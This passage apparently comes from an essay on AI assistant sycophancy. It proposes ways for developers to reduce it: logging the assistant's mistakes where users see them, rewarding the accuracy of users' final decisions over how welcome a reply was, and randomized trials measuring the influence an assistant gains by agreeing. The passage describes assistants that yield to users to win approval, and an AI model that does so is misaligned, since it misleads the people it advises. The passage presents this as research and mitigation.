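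Jones and colleagues found that an assistant gains influence from an accurate record only if users learn the right answers. A developer could therefore have the assistant follow up once the answer is known, for example by asking whether a forecast came true, and record its mistakes where the user can see them. This won't work for questions that never get a clear answer, such as most personal conflicts.

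Developers can also change what they reward. A rating given right after a reply mostly measures how welcome the reply was. That may be enough on matters of taste, but when a question has a right answer, a developer could score the user's final decision, either by waiting for the outcome or by using test questions with known answers. To measure how much influence an assistant gains by agreeing, a developer could randomly assign users to assistants that yield at different rates for several months, then have every assistant offer the same corrections and count how many users accept them.
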